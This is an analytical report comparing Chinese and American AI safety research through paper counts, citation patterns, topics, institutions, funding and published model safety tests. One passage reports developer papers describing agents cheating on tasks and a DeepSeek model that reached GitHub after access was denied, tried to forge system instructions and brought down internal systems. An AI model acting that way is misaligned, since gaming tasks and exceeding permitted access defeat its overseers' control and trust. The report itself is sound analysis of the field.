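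Deng and colleagues separate the two causes by also looking at the references that Chinese authors choose. The share of those references that go to Chinese work has risen almost to the American level. Together, the studies make it likely that home citing raises China's citation figures somewhat, but unlikely that the full correction in *Paper tiger?* is right for AI safety. That correction is based on journal papers, while much of the best-known safety work appears at conferences or as preprints.

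The same doubt applies to the top-cited rate as to the mean. Deng and colleagues cite a Japanese government study which found that 62% of citations to China's most cited tenth of articles came from China, while 24% of citations to the American equivalent came from the United States. Recounting ETO's top-cited safety papers without citations from the authors' own countries would show how much the near-equality depends on those citations. The recount should be read alongside the ordinary count, because it would also magnify any foreign neglect of Chinese work.

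Deng and colleagues tried measuring how later researchers use a paper instead of how many cite it. Suppose 80 later papers cite a study but not an older work it builds on, 10 cite both, and 10 cite only the older work. The score is (80 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.7, which suggests the new study has largely replaced the older one. Chinese papers have been approaching American ones on measures of this kind. But these measures still rely on citations, and a study can be valuable for safety because it confirms an old result.

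### Awards and lists of leading scientists

New papers are also hard to compare by citations because they have had little time to collect them. Concordia AI instead used awards and Stanford rankings, which 8 of its 11 key groups had in May 2024. These reflect the senior authors' past careers more than the safety papers themselves.

Concordia AI relied on researchers' own reports of their awards, so it could have missed some. The Stanford list could have the same home bias as other citation-based rankings.

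Concordia AI treated the honours as a predictor of the quality of future safety work. This is a reasonable guess, since good scientists often do well in a new subject. Testing it would mean checking whether groups with honours later produced better safety papers than groups without them, but only three groups lack an honour, so there is little to compare.

The test was also easier for large groups to pass, because only one senior author needed an honour. If each senior author had a 15% chance of holding either honour, a group with two would pass 28% of the time and a group with eight 73% of the time. Concordia AI did not apply the test to American groups, so eight out of 11 might be high, ordinary or low for frontier safety laboratories. The figure can't support a claim that Chinese research is as good as American research, or that it is worse.

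Experts could get more direct evidence from the papers themselves by judging a random sample from both countries with the names and institutions removed, or by trying to reproduce the results. For a paper that proposes a defence, the most useful check may be whether the defence still works when someone else attacks it.

### Which safety problems each country studies

National totals can hide large differences in subject, and the clearest recent evidence comes from research on fairness. Shrestha and colleagues searched several databases and the FAccT conference, checked the papers by hand and applied one definition of AI bias to every country. The United States had authors on 389 of the 692 papers, the United Kingdom on 79, and China and Germany on 60 each. That is about 15 Chinese papers for every 100 American ones, compared with 57 in ETO's broad count of safety papers.

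China's weakness was concentrated in some parts of the subject. The table gives each country's share of authorship contributions.

| Subject of AI bias papers | Papers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fairness and reducing bias | 319 | 55.4% | 1.5% |
| Health and clinical AI | 115 | 45.7% | 4.0% |
| Language models | 151 | largest share | 19.1% |
| Recommender systems | 69 | largest share | 19.1% |

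Chinese researchers contributed little to general work on what fairness means and how to measure it, but ranked second in research on bias in language models and recommender systems. Among the leading institutions, Tsinghua contributed nearly as much as Google to the language-model papers, and Renmin University of China was among those that most often supplied the first author. China has large companies and strong technical groups working on language models and recommender systems. General fairness research grew partly out of American disputes about race, credit and criminal justice, so China's low share of it may reflect different local concerns.

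A 1.5% share of the general fairness papers would be about five papers, so missing a few would change the share noticeably. Still, the shares differ between countries by more than chance would produce, according to Shrestha and colleagues' statistical test. A tally that includes a lot of general fairness work will make China look weaker than one that concentrates on language models.

The main evidence on attacks and interpretability is still the 2022 study by Toner and Acharya, in which China was closer to the United States in robustness. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study notes that Chinese interest in robustness was growing and that the European Union had long been active in interpretability. Comparing only two countries can easily miss Europe's contribution. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2* examined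 the 18 clusters that Toney and Probasco had selected. The United States and China led overall, but at least one European country was in the top three for 13 of the 18.

The field has since moved towards the subjects in which China was stronger. Silva found that safety papers at ten conferences shifted from interpretability towards robustness and defence between 2020 and 2025. This shift could have raised China's share of safety papers even if researchers in each country had kept to their old specialities. Silva's data are not divided by country, so they can't show whether it did.

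Paper counts are more even in governance research. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) sorted papers by the kinds of AI system that European law treats as forbidden or high-risk. The United States came first, sometimes jointly, in eight of nine categories. China had as many papers as the United States on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities (13 each) and on biometric identification (7 each). It had fewer on predictive policing (4 compared with 7) and on managing workers (7 compared with 10). With counts this low, a few more papers from one research group could change the rankings.

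A country's institutions may take an interest in a subject even if few papers on it are published there. Interpretability is one of the subjects on which China has published relatively little, but *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), which compared policy and company documents, found that Chinese documents treated the difficulty of understanding AI systems as a basic safety problem. The company SenseTime wrote of an "interpretability risk". The comparison also found moderate agreement about several risks, including bias, lack of robustness and dangerous capabilities.

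There seems to be no published comparison by country of research on deception and loss of control, which are central to the frontier sense of safety. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranks the main subjects of language-model research in the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and finds that reducing false statements is a priority in all three. However, mistakes by a model are a different problem from deliberate deception, and a ranking of the ten largest subjects is too coarse to identify work on deception.

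Silva's collection would be a good place to start such a comparison because its 2,182 safety papers were all selected under one definition and come from conferences where both Chinese and American researchers publish. Adding the authors' affiliations and more specific topics would show whether Chinese groups study these dangers less than American groups do, or mainly publish more on everything else.

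## Where the work is done, and what paper counts leave out

Universities write most AI safety papers, in China as elsewhere. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's figures for 2019 to 2024, seven of the ten organisations with the most safety articles are universities. Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 articles, ahead of Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The table compares them with some other leading organisations.

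| Organisation | Safety articles | Top-cited articles | Top-cited share (calculated) | Mean citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 126 | 20% | 90.3 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 145 | 25% | 56.5 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 83 | 17% | 50.9 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 86 | 19% | 73.5 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 93 | 21% | 71.1 |
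| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 87 | 21% | 84.4 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 86 | 26% | 99.7 |

Tsinghua has more top-cited articles than any other organisation, and its top-cited share is nearly twice China's average. Carnegie Mellon's top-cited articles have 366 citations each on average, compared with 163 for Tsinghua's. The two universities' other articles have similar averages, about 24 and 22.

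In ETO's previous edition, Tsinghua was fifth and the only top-ten organisation outside the United States. The academy and the Technical University of Munich have since entered the top ten. Chinese research has grown, but ETO's revision of its affiliation data also seems to have removed many more American articles than Chinese ones. That would push American universities down the ranking even if they had published as much as before.

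The Chinese Academy of Sciences ranks high partly because it is much bigger than a university. It runs more than 100 research institutes, and several in Beijing, such as the Institute of Automation and the Institute of Computing Technology, have large AI groups. ETO lists the academy as a single organisation but lists Berkeley separately from the other University of California campuses. Adding those campuses together would probably put the University of California above the academy. The academy's 494 articles therefore come from separate institutes, some of which may have little contact with one another, rather than from one safety programme nearly as large as Tsinghua's.

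China's output is somewhat more concentrated than America's. Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences took part in up to 16% of China's safety articles, while Carnegie Mellon and MIT took part in up to 9% of America's. But most Chinese safety research comes from dozens of other institutions, none of which is in ETO's top ten.

Chinese companies publish far fewer safety articles than the largest American ones. Tencent has 162, Alibaba 125 and Baidu 76, compared with 326 for Microsoft, 241 for IBM and 194 for Amazon. Together, these three Chinese companies contributed to at most about 5% of China's safety articles, while the six American companies in ETO's top ten contributed to at most 11% of American articles. However, Alibaba has one more article than Meta, and its articles have slightly more citations on average.

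The company ranking is a poor guide to frontier safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, partly because they release much of their work on their own websites. ByteDance is missing too, although Concordia AI named ByteDance's Responsible AI team as a key group in 2024.

### Beijing, Shanghai and the state-backed laboratories

Universities are also prominent in the narrower count. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that 20 of the 28 key groups on Concordia AI's latest list, identified from papers' senior authors, are at universities.

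Many of the institutions that appear most often in Concordia AI's work are in Beijing or Shanghai. Beijing has Tsinghua, Peking University, Microsoft Research Asia and the main computing institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Shanghai has Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Important groups elsewhere include those at Tianjin University and the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei. Tencent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, and Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

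The members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) are similarly concentrated in Beijing. CnAISDA began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the government research institute CAICT. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, also lists Peking University and the Institute of Automation. Of these six, only the Shanghai AI Laboratory is outside Beijing. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

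Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test models itself, although several of its members tested models. A paper by one of these members counts towards that member's total, so CnAISDA could become important in policy without appearing in a ranking of institutions.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most visible safety programme of the state-backed laboratories. According to ChinaTalk, it accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, which is about six a month at the April 2026 rate of 57. EconoTimes describes these as papers the laboratory co-authored, so its share of the work is less than one in ten if university researchers wrote much of each paper.

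The laboratory is less prominent in ETO's broader count. It is outside the top ten, so it has at most 326 safety articles there, less than 5% of China's total. This makes sense because the laboratory was founded only in 2020, works mainly on large models, and had little time to publish the older kinds of robustness and fairness research that make up much of ETO's data.

Besides its safety work, the laboratory develops the InternLM family of language models. Elmgren and Guest note in an earlier study, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, that the laboratory's main aims are to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. Its OpenCompass platform lets developers compare models on many tests, including some for truthfulness and resistance to attack. In 2026 the laboratory released a safety platform, Shu'an.

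BAAI also trains its own models. Elmgren and Guest thought it had probably contributed more to safety by bringing Chinese and foreign experts together than through its technical work. Paper counts leave out those meetings. Some public bodies do specialise in safety, but they are much smaller than the general AI laboratories. One is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works under the city government.

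### Does money explain this pattern?

Nick Corvino argues in ChinaTalk that universities and state-backed laboratories do China's AI safety research because almost nobody else can pay for it. In the United States and Britain, a small group can spend years on an unpopular idea if it persuades one wealthy donor to fund it. China has 539 billionaires, whose combined wealth of $2.2 trillion is about a quarter of what American billionaires have. But Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, while American charities received $557 billion, about 27 times as much.

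Companies gave 77% of Chinese donations and individuals 22%, while in the United States individuals gave 67%. Health and education together received more than 60% of Chinese giving. Corvino links this to the 2016 Charity Law, which requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and encourages donations to causes the state already approves. According to EconoTimes, a 2023 amendment added Communist Party leadership to the law's principles.

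Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap. Under China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. For a temporary project, the money must pass through the partner's bank account. Corvino cites research by Shawn Shieh of the British charity ODI, who found that many Chinese non-profits got 80–90% of their funding from abroad before the law and 80–90% from within China a few years later.

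The law and the overall donation figures are clear enough, but nobody has measured how much of the money reaches independent AI safety researchers. Corvino estimates Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year but gives no comparable figure for China. EconoTimes reports that Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but notes that this figure does not show how much went to AI safety.

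A lack of donations can explain why China has few independent safety organisations, but it is not needed to explain why universities write most of the papers, since they also do so in the United States and Europe, largely with public money. It also cannot explain why Tencent and Alibaba publish fewer safety papers than Microsoft, because all three companies can afford to pay researchers. How much they publish depends more on what they want from research and whether they benefit from publishing it.

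More donations would probably increase the number of Chinese papers only modestly. If donors funded 50 independent researchers who each wrote two papers a year, that would add 100 papers a year. Without them, Concordia AI's database would grow by nearly 700 papers a year at the April 2026 rate. In ETO's broader count, 100 papers would be less than 5% of China's estimated output for 2024.

Funding may matter more for which questions people study. The Cognitive Revolution's account of Nathan Labenz's visit describes independent organisations as the source of nearly the whole Western field and reports no equivalent sector in China. Chinese safety researchers are mostly professors and students with ordinary academic careers. One professor who had published extensively on safety told Labenz that his colleagues did not discuss estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch. He considered *AI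 2027*, a widely read American scenario about a rapid advance in AI, "too political".

Universities can still take up unusual subjects. Chinese researchers have studied whether models can copy themselves, for example. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of a safety hub at Tsinghua's College of AI. The research on display there cited three independent Western organisations, Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research, as sources of earlier work or inspiration. This supports Corvino's view that independent groups can develop an idea before large institutions adopt it. It also means Chinese universities can build on such ideas without similar groups in China.

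Some Chinese ideas seem to have developed separately. At another event in Shanghai, Labenz saw a method for isolating dangerous knowledge in a "mixture of experts", a model made of many smaller networks that handle different inputs. The developers could then switch off or remove the networks containing that knowledge. The Cognitive Revolution compares the method to work by the American company AE Studio with Anthropic, but reports finding no published paper on the Chinese version, so paper counts will leave it out until one appears.

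### Publishing research and testing products

A company can publish many safety papers without publishing safety tests of the products it sells. SemiAnalysis counted published test results, not papers, and found them for 31 of 857 Chinese releases, or 3.6%. According to The Indian Express, the releases date from 2021 to 15 September 2026, and only nine had results available at or before launch. There was no safety disclosure for 813 releases, which leaves 13 with some statement that apparently did not qualify as a result.

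Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes the method in more detail. SemiAnalysis collected 741 product models and 116 research models, then searched their accompanying documents. To qualify, a release needed a number or a substantial finding on a subject such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. A general statement that the company had trained the model safely did not count. DeepSeek's statement that it evaluates its models and attacks them to find weaknesses, for example, would not qualify on its own.

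SemiAnalysis also did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. This makes sense, since a small version may be easier to attack than a large one, but it lowers the percentage. Suppose a company releases ten families of models with six sizes in each, and publishes results for the largest model in three families. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, it has disclosed results for three of 60 releases, or 5%, even though it has published results for at least one model in 30% of its families. Companies name and divide their releases differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank them.

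Counting companies instead of models gives figures far above 3.6%. ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*, a report on Concordia AI's 2025 review, says that nine of 13 leading Chinese developers had published technical reports but only three (23%) had given specific safety results. None had published results on chemical or biological misuse or on loss of control. The Cognitive Revolution puts the number of companies that publish safety evaluations at five out of ten (50%) by mid-2026. The two sets of companies may differ, so the rise is uncertain. The three percentages can all be right, because a company is counted even if it publishes results for only one model.

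Chinese companies also do a lot of testing that outsiders never see. Before launching a public chatbot, a company normally has to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, the requirements include a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. The company also has to run reportedly between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions to check that the model refuses forbidden requests without refusing too many ordinary ones.

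China's official safety tests deal mostly with political content and social issues, according to Matt Sheehan in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A company could therefore complete months of official testing without learning whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological danger and loss of control. This finding matters more for frontier safety than the 3.6% figure, because counting model families instead of individual models would not change it.

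The companies' technical papers contain other evidence about safety. In the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, the analyst Alex Colville reviewed papers that Chinese developers published in 2026 and found descriptions of agents cheating on their tasks. DeepSeek reported that one of its models reached the software site GitHub after the company had denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. A paper count would miss such a report if the compiler classified the whole document as a description of a new model. Colville also found that other companies left out much more, so the lack of reported incidents in their papers is weak evidence that nothing happened.

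OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major models, but American companies also release many small and specialised versions. Nobody can tell how China's 3.6% compares with the American level until someone applies SemiAnalysis's rules to all these American models.

In December 2025 an independent panel graded the safety practices of AI developers in both countries for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that all three Chinese companies received a grade in the D range, with Alibaba Cloud lowest, while Anthropic came first. Alibaba, as noted above, has slightly more safety articles than Meta in ETO's data. The grades depend on the panel's judgement and on what companies disclose. The reviewers also praised Chinese rules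 on content labelling and incident reporting. Even so, the grades show that the number of papers a company publishes can be a poor measure of its own safety practices.

### The dispute over maturity

People disagree about how developed Chinese safety research has become. Concordia AI's reports describe a growing research community. Its 2025 review, as ZDNet Korea summarises it, found that output had risen from 11 to 26 papers a month within a year, and that Chinese researchers had begun to work actively on subjects they had hardly studied before, including how to align systems more capable than people and how to detect deception. Monthly output was about 36 papers by June 2025 and 57 by April 2026.

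The number of key groups has grown less steadily. ZDNet Korea reported that it had tripled by the 2025 review, which would mean a little over 30 groups if the count started from the 11 listed in Concordia AI's spring 2024 report. The 2026 list has 28. Concordia AI may have changed its criteria again, or some groups may have published too little to stay on the list. Either way, the recent growth in papers seems to come from existing groups publishing more, or from researchers outside the key groups, rather than from a steady rise in the number of key groups.

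Elmgren, Singer and Guest took a less favourable view in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). They welcomed recent progress but judged that China's safety ecosystem "remains far less mature than its US counterpart" in both technical research and policy. They noted that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget. Chinese evaluations had also included little on dangers such as strategic deception and the spread of chemical and biological weapons until the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a set of tests in July 2025. Those tests used software from Britain's AI Security Institute and resembled British and American tests in their methods and the risks they covered.

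Elmgren and colleagues also looked at companies' safety promises. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body linked to CAICT. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that some of them, notably DeepSeek, were missing from a second round in 2025, and that no Chinese signatory of a separate international pledge, made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, had fulfilled it.

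In a comment below the article, a reader called it "highly misleading". The reader argued that the supposed second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, so companies had no reason to sign it yet. The reader also said that in July 2025, seven months after signing the original commitments, DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed how they were carrying them out.

If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence does not suggest it had lost interest, and Elmgren and colleagues gave the companies too little credit. But a company's account of its own compliance is not independent evidence. The commitments included setting up safety teams and attacking models to find weaknesses, which a company can do without publishing the results. DeepSeek could therefore keep its promises and still have few releases among the 31 that SemiAnalysis found.

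The objection does not affect the criticism about the Seoul pledge, which still applied in 2026. The Cognitive Revolution describes a real failure by Chinese signatories to publish their promised plans for managing frontier risks. Labenz suspected that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job and think it improper to publish their own. That could explain the missing plans without implying indifference, but outsiders still have less to inspect.

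Paper counts support Concordia AI's claim more directly than they challenge Elmgren and colleagues' judgement, because a research community can grow eightfold and still be less mature than an older one. The counts also leave out much of what Elmgren and colleagues had in mind, such as evaluators with their own budgets, published company policies and independent organisations. Their view of technical research is more open to revision, because Chinese groups have published hundreds of papers since October 2025 and Tsinghua has opened its safety hub.

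Tests of finished models are another way to compare the countries, though they measure safeguards rather than research. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI's ratings of 47 models and the work of FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, gave similar rankings. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the strongest safeguards, and Chinese models were easier to misuse. But Labenz argued that much of the difference between the countries would disappear without those two American companies.
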